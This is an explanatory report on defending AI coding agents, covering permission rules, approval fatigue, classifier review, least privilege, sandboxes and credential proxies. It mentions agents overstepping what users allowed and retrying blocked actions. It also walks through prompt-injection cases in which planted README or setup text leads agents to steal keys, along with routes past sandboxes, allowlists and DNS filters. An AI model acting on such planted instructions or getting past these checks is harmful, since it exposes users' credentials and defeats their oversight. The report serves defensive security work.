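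In the date-bug job, the rule about the .env file protects very little, because the database password is also in the environment variables. The team could deny the whole shell tool, which would remove it from the list of tools the model receives, but then the agent couldn't run the tests. To keep the shell but block the file, the team needs the operating system to enforce the limit, regardless of the command's text.

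Permission rules are still worth having. They prevent accidents, take very little compute to check, and apply the same way even when the model's behavior varies between runs. They work well for tools that do one narrow thing, such as posting a comment, because the call specifies the whole action and the harness can check all of it. They work worst for the shell, which can do almost anything.

### One approval that covered almost everything

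When no rule decides whether a tool call runs, the harness can ask a person. Developers who want to save time soon turn their answers into rules. *Stealing Environment Keys from Cursor IDE with a Malicious README* (Odson and Morris, 2026) showed in May 2026 how much one such answer can permit. Odson and Morris published it through 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI products.

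When Cursor's agent proposed a new command, the user could approve it once or add it to a list of commands that run without further approval. Cursor often ran simple commands through a launcher, a program that executes whatever command follows its name, and it added only the launcher to the list. A user who chose the list option for a harmless command therefore approved nearly anything the agent might later run through that launcher.

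The attacker supplied a project description that presented its instructions as the way to fix an error. Cursor followed them, searching the environment variables for API keys and opening a web address that contained a key. The attacker's server recorded the address. Cursor never asked the user to approve these actions because its permission system already allowed them.

Odson and Morris think many Cursor users have approved the launcher, but didn't count them. Figures for other agents suggest that broad approvals are common. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run any program it can write in Python. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half the active users of its command-line tool had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026, and many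 of these rules were just as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Harnesses can make this mistake less likely by showing users exactly what a saved approval covers. Claude Code leaves out the option to save a rule when its prompt can't show everything the rule would allow. Codex sometimes suggests saving a rule based on the opening words of a command. OpenAI advises reading the suggestion carefully before accepting it, but users save rules so that they don't have to read prompts carefully.

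### A command that didn't show what would run

A careful user who approves each command separately can still be misled. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026), published by 0DIN in June 2026, describes a second case. A developer asked Claude Code to get an unfamiliar project running. The project stopped with an error message that named a setup command, and Claude ran that command, as most programmers would have. The setup script fetched text from an online record that the attacker controlled, and ran it. This gave the attacker full use of the developer's account on that machine.

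No file in the project contained the harmful instruction. A reviewer could have read every file and found only a script that fetched a setting. That script should have been a warning sign, but scripts like it are common in real projects. The command Claude ran was shorter and looked even less suspicious.

Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show what a setup command will run, including the scripts it calls and anything those scripts fetch. This would have exposed the attack if the user had read the result. But a real setup can run thousands of lines of other people's code, and the attacker can change the fetched text between the check and the run. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* also reports 0DIN's simpler advice to treat setup instructions in unfamiliar projects as untrusted code, whatever the agent recommends. In practice,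 this means running them in an environment without secrets.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out whether people notice the harmful ones, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

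The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue.

The study probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. The testers were working on somebody else's code in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them, and a developer with production passwords on the machine might check more carefully. Anthropic also had a product to promote as the alternative. Still, approval prompts would look like a dependable defence only if the result were wrong by a very large factor.

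Users do push back on other kinds of question, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans. A team might therefore get more from its reviewers by asking a few questions about whole changes than by asking hundreds about single commands.

In the date-bug job, nobody is available to ask while the agent works. The team could require a maintainer's approval before the job starts, but the maintainer would be approving a bug report that looks normal. Approval at the end is more useful because the maintainer can see the changes before the agent pushes them.

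### A classifier that approves for the user

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue with auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. It introduced auto mode as an option in March 2026 and began making it the default for individual and team subscribers in August. OpenAI has a similar feature for Codex. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the reviewer as another Codex agent whose narrower job is to decide whether an action that crosses the sandbox's boundary should run. Among other things, the reviewer blocks attempts to search for credentials or send them to untrusted destinations.

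Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a three-step decision. Tools that can't change anything, such as text search, run immediately, as do calls that match the user's narrow allow rules. Edits to files inside the project also run without review. Everything else, including shell commands that no narrow rule covers, goes to the classifier. Auto mode ignores allow rules that would let an agent run arbitrary code, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier.

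The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, under instructions from Anthropic to err on the side of blocking. If the first answer is to block, the classifier processes the same material again with longer reasoning and gives a final answer. Anthropic published error rates for both stages.

| Test set | What counts as an error | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Blocking a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
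| 52 real cases where Claude overstepped | Allowing a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Allowing a dangerous action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the product far less annoying but somewhat less safe. That may be the right tradeoff for a developer at work. A team whose agent reads bug reports from strangers overnight might prefer the quick check alone, since a blocked action would only delay a fix.

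The 17% figure comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks Claude to clean up a pull request has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

When the classifier blocks a tool call, Claude can try again. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness hands the decision to the user, or stops the program if no user is present. This limit matters because, at a miss rate of 5.7%, three independent attempts would give an attacker about a 16% chance of getting at least one past the classifier. But the attacker would first have to get the model to make those attempts.

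### What the classifier doesn't see

Anthropic shows the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, to keep an attacker's wording from misleading it as well as Claude. Anthropic withholds the web pages, files and command output that Claude has read, because planted instructions are usually there, and withholds Claude's explanations so that a misled Claude can't persuade the classifier. If Claude tries to send the contents of a .env file to an unknown address, the classifier can detect from the user's messages that the user never asked for this.

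This protection depends on the user's messages coming from the user. Two of the workflows that Guan attacked put a stranger's text into the opening prompt. If the date-bug job did the same, a classifier could mistake the stranger's requests for the team's. The team would do better to have the agent fetch the issue with a tool, because the classifier doesn't see tool results.

A separate program scans tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning to anything suspicious before Claude reads it. An attacker therefore has to get past the scan and mislead Claude into making a tool call that looks acceptable to a model that hasn't read the attacker's text.

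Auto mode is much better at protecting the password than at keeping a backdoor out of the code. The classifier would review any attempt to add a login key to the machine or install a scheduled job, and it has instructions to block both. But the date-handling code is inside the project, and the classifier doesn't review edits there. Anthropic reasons that developers can review those edits later through version control. The classifier's list of exceptions also allows the agent to push to the working branch, which it has to do to deliver any work.

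### How well auto mode did in later tests

In the study with the paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Auto mode stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved. Requiring both to approve would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone, raising the total from 937 to 943 out of 1,053, so human review added almost nothing, at least for obvious dangers and tired reviewers.

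Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those with auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, then attacked the classifier by inserting artificial misdeeds into real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a repository was public. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, which suggests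 that the improvement generalized beyond the examples.

The prompt injection tests are the most relevant to the stranger's issue. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each in Claude Code and Codex.

| Harness and model | Successful attacks without a reviewing model | Successful attacks with one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
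| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models had resisted almost every attack without auto mode, so its classifier had hardly anything left to stop. The zero successes with auto mode therefore can't show how good the classifier is. The Codex figures are more informative about reviewing models in general, since adding a reviewing model removed about 70% of the successes. Those figures describe a version of Codex from July 2026, and OpenAI updated its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

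Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks in advance on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and didn't revise them when they failed. Earlier that month, the AI Now Institute had shown that planted text could get an attacker's commands past both auto mode and Codex's auto-review.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is compatible with a study in which people caught so little, because reviewing two important changes a week is a different job from answering fifty prompts an hour.

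### A policy for one task

Rules and classifiers usually apply to everything an agent does. A tighter approach, which security engineers call least privilege, is to give the agent only the permissions its current task needs. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines privilege escalation as any action outside the smallest set that would fulfil the user's request, whether the cause was a planted instruction or a dishonest user.

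Nobody knows T_q beforehand. The team can't list the files the agent will have to edit until somebody has found the bug. Any practical policy is therefore a guess at T_q, and it will either leave out something the agent needs or include something an attacker can use.

Most current systems guess which permissions an agent will need and grant too many. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) cite a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. They also give the example of an agent that has to summarise the open issues in one repository, which requires only two read-only tools. If the user connects it to GitHub with an ordinary broad token, the agent gets about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and can use them in every repository the user can access.

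A narrower token would solve this only until the next task, such as fixing a failing build, requires different permissions. Progent adjusts the policy as the agent works. According to Parkinson and colleagues, it can narrow the agent's permissions automatically but needs approval to widen them. Requiring approval brings back some of the fatigue, though for far fewer decisions.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, by Iyer and Babu (2026), instead proposes hiding dangerous tools from the model until they are needed. An agent summarising an email doesn't need a tool that sends email, so the model doesn't receive one. The program reveals a risky tool only when the tool lies on the shortest acceptable route to the goal and a trusted source, such as the user, has confirmed the action. To favour safer routes, the program by default counts one high-risk step as much as nine low-risk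 ones.

In tests with seven models, this stopped planted instructions from triggering hidden high-risk tools, while the agents could still finish tasks that legitimately needed those tools. The protection failed when the attacker's text could forge the confirmation. It also can't prevent a tool from being misused once the user has authorised it. The agent fixing the date bug has that authorisation from the start, because the team asked it to edit code and push the result.

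### Tracking where data came from

Some policies track information through the session as well as checking each action. In CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, one model writes a short program from the user's request before it sees any outside text. A second model, which has no tools, reads the outside text and extracts values from it. The software that runs the program records each value's source and checks it before passing the value to a tool. Outside text can therefore supply values such as a date or a name but can't add steps to the program.

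That works well for a request like "send Bob the document he asked for", where the steps are clear in advance. It works less well for debugging, because the agent has to read the bug report and the code before it knows what to do next.

The policy below applies the same principle more crudely to the date-bug job. It labels the whole session instead of individual values.

```
labels = {outsider}            # a stranger wrote the issue

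before each tool call:
    if it sends data out of the job:
        deny if labels contains both outsider and secret
        allow if the destination is this repository
        deny otherwise
    allow if it reads or edits a file in src/
    allow if it runs the tests
    deny otherwise

after each tool call:
    if it could have read a secret, add secret to labels
```

The agent can read the code, fix the bug and run the tests, but the policy blocks it from pushing the fix. The tests connected to the database, so they could have read the password, and the session now has both labels. The policy is working as the team wrote it, since the agent might have put the password in the commit, but the job is useless if the agent can't push the fix.

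The team can fix this by moving the database tests to a later job that has no agent and keeping the other secrets out of the environment that the remaining tests inherit. The session then never gets the second label, so the push goes through. Most of the security comes from these changes, and the policy mainly forces the team to make them.

The repaired policy still allows the tests to run whatever code they contain, so only a sandbox can stop that code from contacting an outside server. It also allows every edit in the source folder, including one that adds a backdoor.

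### How much usefulness a policy costs

Ji and colleagues built a more complete system called SEAgent. It gives each agent, tool and database fixed security labels and records how information moves between them. It then allows each action, blocks it or asks the user, depending on the path that led to it. In tests on two standard collections of attacks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Agents using SEAgent completed about as many tasks as an agent with no protection.

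Not every design achieves this result. With IsolateGPT, an earlier design that gives each tool its own isolated model, task success was up to 34% lower than the unprotected agent's, and tasks with several tools triggered false alarms in up to 20% of cases. This may be partly because IsolateGPT has a model plan the work and then restricts the agent to that plan, so a poor plan blocks legitimate steps. Ji and colleagues object that a planning model is also a new target for attackers.

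SEAgent's result of zero is encouraging, but it comes from an easier setting than a coding job. The two collections mostly test assistants with specific tools, such as one for sending messages or one for making payments, and a label on such a tool gives the policy a good deal of information. A shell can read, write, send and delete, so no single label fits it. Ji and colleagues also assume that the tools are trustworthy, which excludes malicious MCP servers.

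Radosevich and Halloran's scanner, McpSafetyScanner, addresses that assumption. It uses language-model agents to examine the tools and data an MCP server offers, work out how an attacker could misuse them, and search for similar known flaws and ways to fix them. It then writes a report for the developer. Radosevich and Halloran recommend running the scanner before releasing a server, so that the developer can restrict a dangerous tool instead of relying on every user's model to refuse to use it.

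The team with the date bug could learn from a scan like this that a server offers unrestricted access to files, which would be a good reason to limit it to a narrower folder or not use it. But a scan can't prove that a server is safe, because a scanner built on language models may miss a flaw, and an outsider who runs the server can change it after the scan.

### The Rule of Two

A policy that judges each call separately can approve a series of calls that together do harm. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and named limits on combined actions and enforcement at the moment of the tool call as the two main gaps in current systems.

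Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" is a simple limit of this kind. It lets an agent combine at most two of three named capabilities in one session without human supervision. The date-bug job has all three.

| Capability | Where the job gets it | How the team could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Processing untrusted input | The stranger's issue | A maintainer describes the bug in new words and gives the agent only that |
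| Access to secrets or sensitive systems | The environment variables | Run the agent in a job that holds no secrets |
| Changing things or communicating outside | Pushing, commenting and using the internet | The agent leaves a proposed change in a file, and somebody else decides whether to push it |

Removing the secrets looks like the best choice for this team, because the agent can keep working on strangers' reports without supervision. The agent then needs a way to reach its model without holding the key, and to deliver the fix without holding the repository token.

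The rule has to apply to the whole session, because an agent that reads a password, gives up its access and then opens a stranger's issue still has the password in its prompt. Parkinson and colleagues therefore keep each label until the session's context is gone. They also propose charging the agent more for new permissions as it gets closer to the limit. They multiply the price by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of the three capabilities that the session has already used. The multiplier is 1.5 after one capability and 3 after two, and the system refuses the third outright. They have not yet tested whether an agent would request fewer permissions because of these prices.

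The Rule of Two would have prevented most of the thefts described so far, since they needed text from an outsider, access to a secret and a way to send it out. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI similarly blamed the AI Now attack on the habit of combining untrusted data, command execution and a sensitive environment in one process, with only a classifier as a guard.

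The rule offers much less protection against backdoors. Microsoft found somebody testing an attack on a copy of a large documentation project, where an agent could search and read files and open pull requests. A planted feature request led the agent to add a hidden script to a page. The script would have stolen visitors' login sessions if anyone had merged and published the change. The attack used untrusted input and the power to change something, but it didn't need a secret. The rule forbids that combination only if the team counts its own source code as a sensitive system, and an agent that fixes code needs access to that code.

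### Safe decisions that leak a secret together

Even when each stage has a good rule, an attack can succeed where one stage passes its work to the next. Elad Meged's attacks on Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's agents, which the security firm Novee made public in July 2026, all used such handovers. For example, Anthropic's harness published the output of a command it had approved.

The harness for Google's agent failed to enforce an operator's restriction. Help Net Security reports that the attack on the agent worked in the configuration Google recommends for workflows that read untrusted text. OpenAI's Codex had a sandbox that protected a list of important paths, but in a workflow with several stages, one stage could leave something in the shared workspace that the next stage trusted.

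According to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, attackers could steal credentials, run commands on machines the vendors managed, and keep control of an agent by changing workflow files. Other organisations may have the same weaknesses, because the vendors shipped similar default settings to their users.

Meged proposes that a later stage using a command's output make its own check instead of relying on the harness's earlier "read-only" label. That label covers only the command itself. If a command reads a password and a later stage posts the output on a public page, the password has leaked. Meged also worries that paying researchers for one bypass at a time encourages vendors to treat each bypass as fixed without changing the underlying design.

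Meged recommends that teams already running these agents look at everything the agent can write, find what uses it next, and check what permissions that next stage has. In the date-bug project, the agent's comments go to a public page and its commits go to the job that publishes releases. If the jobs share a cache, the agent's files could reach the publishing job too, which is how an attacker could get from Cline's issue-sorting job to its publishing tokens.

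## What does a sandbox keep in, and what still gets out?

A permission rule checks a command before it runs, while a sandbox limits what the command can do while it runs. In the date-bug job, the rule that allows `npm test` also lets through any malicious code in the tests. A sandbox can't detect that code either, but it can stop the code from changing files outside the project or contacting an unknown server.

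### Why the operating system can enforce a limit

A program can open a file or a network connection only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can block the request. A sandbox attaches limits to a process, and every process started from it inherits them. If `npm test` starts a test program, which starts a script, which starts a download tool, the kernel applies the original limits to the download tool, however the command is worded. Anthropic notes that these limits hold even when an allowed command does more than its name suggests.

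A sandbox limits only the processes that start inside it, which in Claude Code are the shell commands. Claude's file tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that the harness runs automatically at set points) run outside it. A sandbox rule against reading the .env file therefore doesn't stop Claude's file-reading tool. To block that tool too, the team needs to add a permission rule for it or run all of Claude Code inside a sandbox or container.

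### Files

A sandbox can limit reading and writing separately. According to a copy of the Codex documentation on git.halfakop.ru, the Linux sandbox lets the agent read the entire file system but write only to the project folder. A few folders inside the project stay read-only, including those that hold Codex's settings and Git's records. If the settings were writable, an agent could edit them to give itself more access in the next session.

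The limits on reading are much looser. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. It has no built-in list of files to block, so the user has to supply one. Both companies presumably chose this default because compilers and other tools load files from many places. With this default, the sandbox stops a command from adding an attacker's key to the authorized_keys file, but the command can still read the user's private key.

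Codex has a newer system, still in beta, that lets users block particular files. OpenAI's *Permissions* explains the format. For the date-bug job, the settings might be:

```toml
default_permissions = "date-bug"

[permissions.date-bug]
extends = ":workspace"        # write only in the project and temp folders

[permissions.date-bug.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"**/*.env" = "deny"           # no reading or writing of .env files

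[shell_environment_policy]
inherit = "core"              # pass only a basic set of variables
```

These settings are easy to defeat by accident. If any configuration file that Codex loads contains an older sandbox setting, Codex normally uses the older system and ignores the new profile, including its rule on .env files. On Linux, Codex searches for files matching the rule's pattern before the sandbox starts, so the rule may miss a file that appears later.

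### Network

Claude Code's sandbox gives commands no direct route to the network. On Linux, they run in a separate network environment whose only exit is a proxy, a program that passes requests on. The proxy runs outside the sandbox and checks the name of each requested site against an allowlist, which starts empty. When a command needs a site that isn't on the list, Claude Code asks the user, or blocks the request if the user has chosen a strict setting.

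In auto mode, Claude instead lists the sites a command needs, and the classifier reviews the list together with the command. An approved site stays open only while that command runs. This is safer than a list that grows throughout a project, because a site needed once for an installation doesn't stay open to every later command.

Codex turns the network off for local commands by default. If a user turns it on, access is unrestricted unless they also turn on a separate proxy feature, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. While that feature is off, a list of allowed sites in a permission profile has no effect. For its own staff, OpenAI uses a managed policy that allows expected sites, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

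### Environment variables and other processes

The harness can also remove secrets from the environment it passes to commands. In Codex, the user chooses whether commands inherit all variables, a basic set or none, and can then add or remove variables by name. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* recommends starting from none or the basic set.

Codex also has a filter that removes any variable with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in its name. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* listed this filter as on by default. By September, the Chinese edition, *示例配置*, listed it as off. It is unclear whether OpenAI changed the program or corrected its documentation, so a team should set the filter explicitly.

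Even when the filter is on, it would miss the most sensitive secret in some projects. It would remove `GITHUB_TOKEN` but keep `DATABASE_URL` and `DB_PASSWORD`. Listing the variables that commands may receive is safer than listing those they may not, because forgetting one then causes a failed build instead of a leak.

A secret that the harness removes from the environment may still be on the disk. Vaughan (2026) reported in July, in *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot*, that Codex saved a copy of the user's shell environment in a plain-text file at the start of each session, so that later commands would have the same settings. Codex left out only two variables, both folder locations, so any API key in the environment went into the file, where a command with ordinary read access could find it.

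The secret may also remain in another running program, which is how Guan got around Copilot's environment filter. A sandbox can keep the agent's commands from reaching it there by hiding other processes. Claude Code's Linux sandbox normally does this, but can't inside some containers. For those, Anthropic offers a weaker mode that exposes information about other processes, and advises using it only when the container already provides enough isolation.

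### What the products do by default

The table gives the defaults for agents on a developer's own computer.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until the user turns it on | On |
| Files that commands can change | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders, or none in read-only mode |
| Files that commands can read | Nearly everything | Everything, on Linux |
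| Network | No sites at first; asks about new ones | Off |
| Secrets in the environment | Passed on unless the user lists them | Passed on unless the user filters them |
| Windows without a Linux layer | No sandbox | Own Windows sandbox |

The rows on files and network for Claude Code apply only if the user has turned on the sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a required program is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. A team that relies on the sandbox should change this default so that Claude Code doesn't start without it.

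When its sandbox is on, Google's Gemini CLI can also change files only in the project and temporary folders. Lisichkin (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2*, found that the sandbox's rules on a Mac deny everything by default and then allow what the agent needs, like the rules in Codex and Cursor. GitHub Copilot's cloud agent runs behind the address firewall that Guan got past.

If the team put the database password in the environment, none of these defaults would keep it from the agent in the date-bug job. Codex's cloud version comes closest, because OpenAI removes user-configured secrets before the agent starts work.

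### Why one limit is not enough

If the team limits the agent's file access but leaves the network open, the stranger's instructions can't make the agent change anything outside the project. They can still make it run a command that reads the password from its environment and sends it to the stranger's server.

Now suppose the team limits network access but not file access. The agent can't contact the stranger directly, but it can change a start-up file or a tool that another program on the machine will use. That program runs outside the sandbox with full network access, so it can send the password for the agent. On a temporary machine the attacker has less time for this, but later steps in the job may still run without a sandbox.

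Anthropic gives the same two reasons for requiring both limits, and warns that an exception to one can undo the other. For instance, an agent allowed to write to a folder of installed programs may effectively gain network access if something outside the sandbox later runs one of those programs.

### Containers and small virtual machines

A developer can also run the entire agent in a separate environment. A container has its own files and list of processes but shares the computer's kernel. A small virtual machine, or microVM, also has its own kernel.

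| | What the agent's commands share with the computer | How they might get out |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Kernel, files and installed programs | A gap in the rules, a kernel flaw, or a trusted program that reads the agent's files |
| Container | Kernel, and any folders the user shares | A kernel flaw, a shared folder, or a connection to a powerful local service |
| Small virtual machine | Hardware, and any folders the user shares | A flaw in the virtual machine software, a shared folder, or a gap in the network rules |

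The stronger sandbox options mainly make it harder to reach the rest of the computer, and don't protect secrets that the user puts inside. OpenAI warns that if someone runs Codex with full access in a development container, a malicious project can send out anything in the container, including Codex's own credentials. GitHub already runs the date-bug job on a virtual machine, which protects the team's laptops but not the password, because the password is on that machine with the agent.

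Docker argues that this kind of isolation is more reliable than checking the text of commands. It cites a flaw in Cursor's command checks that the security company Pillar reported in August 2025 and Cursor fixed in January 2026. Cursor now asks for approval whenever it can't classify a command. Docker has an interest in this argument because it sells a microVM product for agents, but other vendors have also had trouble with text-based rules.

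### The name lookups that Docker missed

Docker Sandboxes checked web connections against its allowlist but forwarded every Domain Name System (DNS) lookup unchecked. A program usually needs a DNS lookup to find a named site's numerical address before connecting to it. OSV's *Docker Sandboxes network egress allowlist bypass via unfiltered DNS resolution* (2026) describes the flaw, CVE-2026-12039, which became public on 18 June 2026.

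A DNS lookup can carry information because the request eventually reaches a server that the name's owner controls. A hijacked agent could put pieces of a secret in the names it looked up, and the attacker could collect them without the agent ever connecting to a forbidden site. The virtual machine worked as intended, but the secret could still leave through a lookup service that Docker had deliberately provided.

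Claude Code's proxy avoids this gap by checking the name first and looking up the address only if the name is on the list. Codex's network proxy runs a different check to catch names that resolve to private addresses. OpenAI calls that check "best-effort" and tells users who expect hostile DNS to add controls at a lower level.

A second flaw in Docker Sandboxes became public on the same day. The product was supposed to block ICMP, the protocol used by the "ping" command. CVELogic's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026) explains that it applied the block only when it first created a network. If Docker's background service restarted, the network came back without the block. Testing the sandbox before a restart would not have revealed the flaw.

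### Files that a trusted program runs later

In July 2026, Pillar published seven ways agents had crossed the boundaries of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) explains that in almost every case the agent left the sandbox intact. It wrote a file it had permission to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran the file or acted on its contents.

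Code editors make this easy because they run many things automatically. An editor may start a project's copy of Python to check its version, or load a list of tasks from a settings file. These features date from when people usually wrote the files themselves. If an agent writes them from inside a sandbox and the editor acts on them from outside, the sandbox's limits on the agent's commands don't apply to what the editor runs.

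Pillar sorted the findings into four kinds.

| What went wrong | Findings | How the vendor responded |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted program ran or obeyed files in the project | Three in Cursor, one in Antigravity | Cursor fixed its three; Google lowered the severity of its one |
| The sandbox allowed everything except a list of dangerous operations | One in Antigravity | Google lowered the severity |
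| The harness trusted a command because of its name | One in Codex | OpenAI fixed it and paid a high-severity reward |
| The agent could use a powerful service outside the sandbox | One affecting Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The three teams disagreed |

The last finding involved Docker Desktop, which many developers use to run containers. Its background service has wide access to the computer, and the sandbox didn't restrict it because it wasn't one of the agent's processes. An agent that could contact the service could use it to do what the sandbox forbade, such as changing files in the user's home folder.

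Lisichkin sent nearly the same report to all three teams. Cursor rated the problem high severity and fixed it. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid a reward, but classed the report as informational and declined to assign a CVE. The Gemini CLI team said it wasn't a bug, because its documentation already described the risk.

OpenAI reasoned that the attack depends on configuration. Its current permission system stops commands from contacting local services of this kind unless the user allows it, and the demonstration required network access, which is off by default. That is a fair point about how many users were exposed, but a developer who turns on the network so the agent can download packages wouldn't expect to give it access to the home folder too. A warning in the documentation helps only those who read it before turning on the network.

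Google said its two Antigravity findings were difficult to exploit because an attacker would first need to trick the user or get them to trust a project containing planted instructions. That may justify a lower severity score, but it is a weak reason to accept a flaw in a sandbox, which is there for cases where planted instructions have already worked.

Pillar sells a product that watches for these handovers between an agent and other programs, so it has an interest in making them look important. Its findings are demonstrations and don't show how often anyone attempts such attacks. Still, the fixes from Cursor and OpenAI confirm that several of the problems were real.

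Claude Code and Codex now block sandboxed commands from changing certain files inside the project. Claude Code's list includes its own settings, shell start-up files, editor settings and the parts of Git's records that can start programs. Lists like this need constant maintenance. One of the Cursor attacks worked because the sandbox protected Git's records only under their usual folder name, and Git can keep them under another. Claude Code's list covers a related case, in which files in the project's main folder would make Git treat that folder as its records.

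Cohen and colleagues recommend asking for approval whenever an agent changes a file that can start a program, and running helper programs under the same limits as the agent. The second is stronger because nobody has to predict which files will be dangerous, but the editor's makers would have to redesign features that assume full access.

### When an allowed site carries the secret out

An allowlist limited to the sites an agent needs can still let secrets out. In the date-bug job, the agent needs GitHub to push its fix, so the team allows `github.com`. This also allows connections to everyone else's projects on GitHub, including the attacker's. Claude Code's proxy can normally read only the site's name because the rest of the connection is encrypted, so it can't distinguish sending a fix to the team's project from sending a password to someone else's.

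Anthropic warns about this, and also that a command can sometimes name an allowed site and reach a different one. This can happen because the proxy checks the name that the command supplies, and some hosting networks serve many sites from the same machines. A team can reduce both risks with its own proxy that decrypts the traffic and checks the full address.

Decryption still wouldn't stop the agent from posting the password in a comment on the team's own public project, because that address would be on the list. The team could block GitHub entirely and let a later step, outside the agent's control, push the fix. Codex's defaults are already similar, since Codex may need approval to record a change in Git and nobody is there to approve it. But a hijacked agent could still hide the password in the fix, as Copilot did, and the later step would publish it. A network limit can protect a secret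 only if nothing the agent writes leaves the machine. A coding agent's work has to leave eventually, so the agent shouldn't have access to the password at all.

### What sandboxes break

Sandboxes interfere with ordinary programming. Anthropic's documentation lists many tools that fail inside Claude Code's sandbox. Docker doesn't work, and neither does a file-watching program that some JavaScript tests use. On a Mac, several cloud tools can't verify secure connections, and Git can't use SSH.

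Database connections would cause the most trouble in the date-bug job. Most database drivers bypass the proxy, so they can't reach the database even if its address is on the allowlist, and the team's tests would fail. The simplest fix is to exclude the test command from the sandbox, but that would give the tests, which the agent can edit, full access to the machine. Moving the database tests to a later job without an agent takes more work but keeps the sandbox useful.

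Package downloads are another common problem. Codex's cloud version installs the project's packages in a setup phase with the network on, then runs the agent with the network off by default. This works well unless the fix requires a new package, in which case the team has to add it to the setup phase or let the agent contact a package registry, where strangers can also publish.

Removing secrets from the environment also breaks tools that need them, often without a useful explanation. *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a tool that reports only that authentication failed, with no sign that Codex had removed its credential. A developer who can't find the cause may turn the filter off.

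When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude Code lets Claude ask to run it again outside the sandbox. In the ordinary mode the user sees a prompt for this, but an existing allow rule that matches the command also approves the second attempt. For the many users with broad allow rules, a command that the sandbox has just blocked could run again with full access and no prompt.

A user can turn off these second attempts. Before Claude Code version 2.1.285, however, the settings file in a downloaded project could turn them back on, so an attacker who had prepared the project could weaken the sandbox without involving the model. The user's choice now takes priority.

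Sandboxes can also reduce the number of commands developers have to approve, because the harness can run commands without prompting the developer when the operating system limits the damage. The software company TrueFoundry reports that Anthropic's internal tests found 84% fewer permission prompts with the sandbox on, which should reduce approval fatigue. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the figure doesn't measure how many builds failed or how many developers turned the sandbox off.

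## Can an agent use a key without holding it?

An agent can use a key without holding it if a credential proxy, a trusted program outside the sandbox, adds the key to the agent's outgoing requests. The agent sends each request with a placeholder where the key should go, or leaves the key out. If planted instructions make the agent print its environment variables, the attacker gets only the placeholder.

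SSH has long let programs log in to remote computers without holding the private key. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a helper program on the developer's computer that keeps the key and signs login requests for programs in the sandbox, so those programs can't read or copy it. Most web services, however, require the key itself in every request, so a credential proxy has to insert it.

### One request from the date-bug job

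Suppose the team runs its agent in Docker Sandboxes, the product whose allowlist didn't cover name lookups. Docker puts the agent in a small virtual machine and runs the proxy outside it. After the agent reads the stranger's issue, the harness has to query the model, which requires an API key.

1. The harness sends a request to `api.anthropic.com`. Web requests usually carry keys in headers, labelled fields that come before the content. Here the header for the key contains only the text `proxy-managed`.
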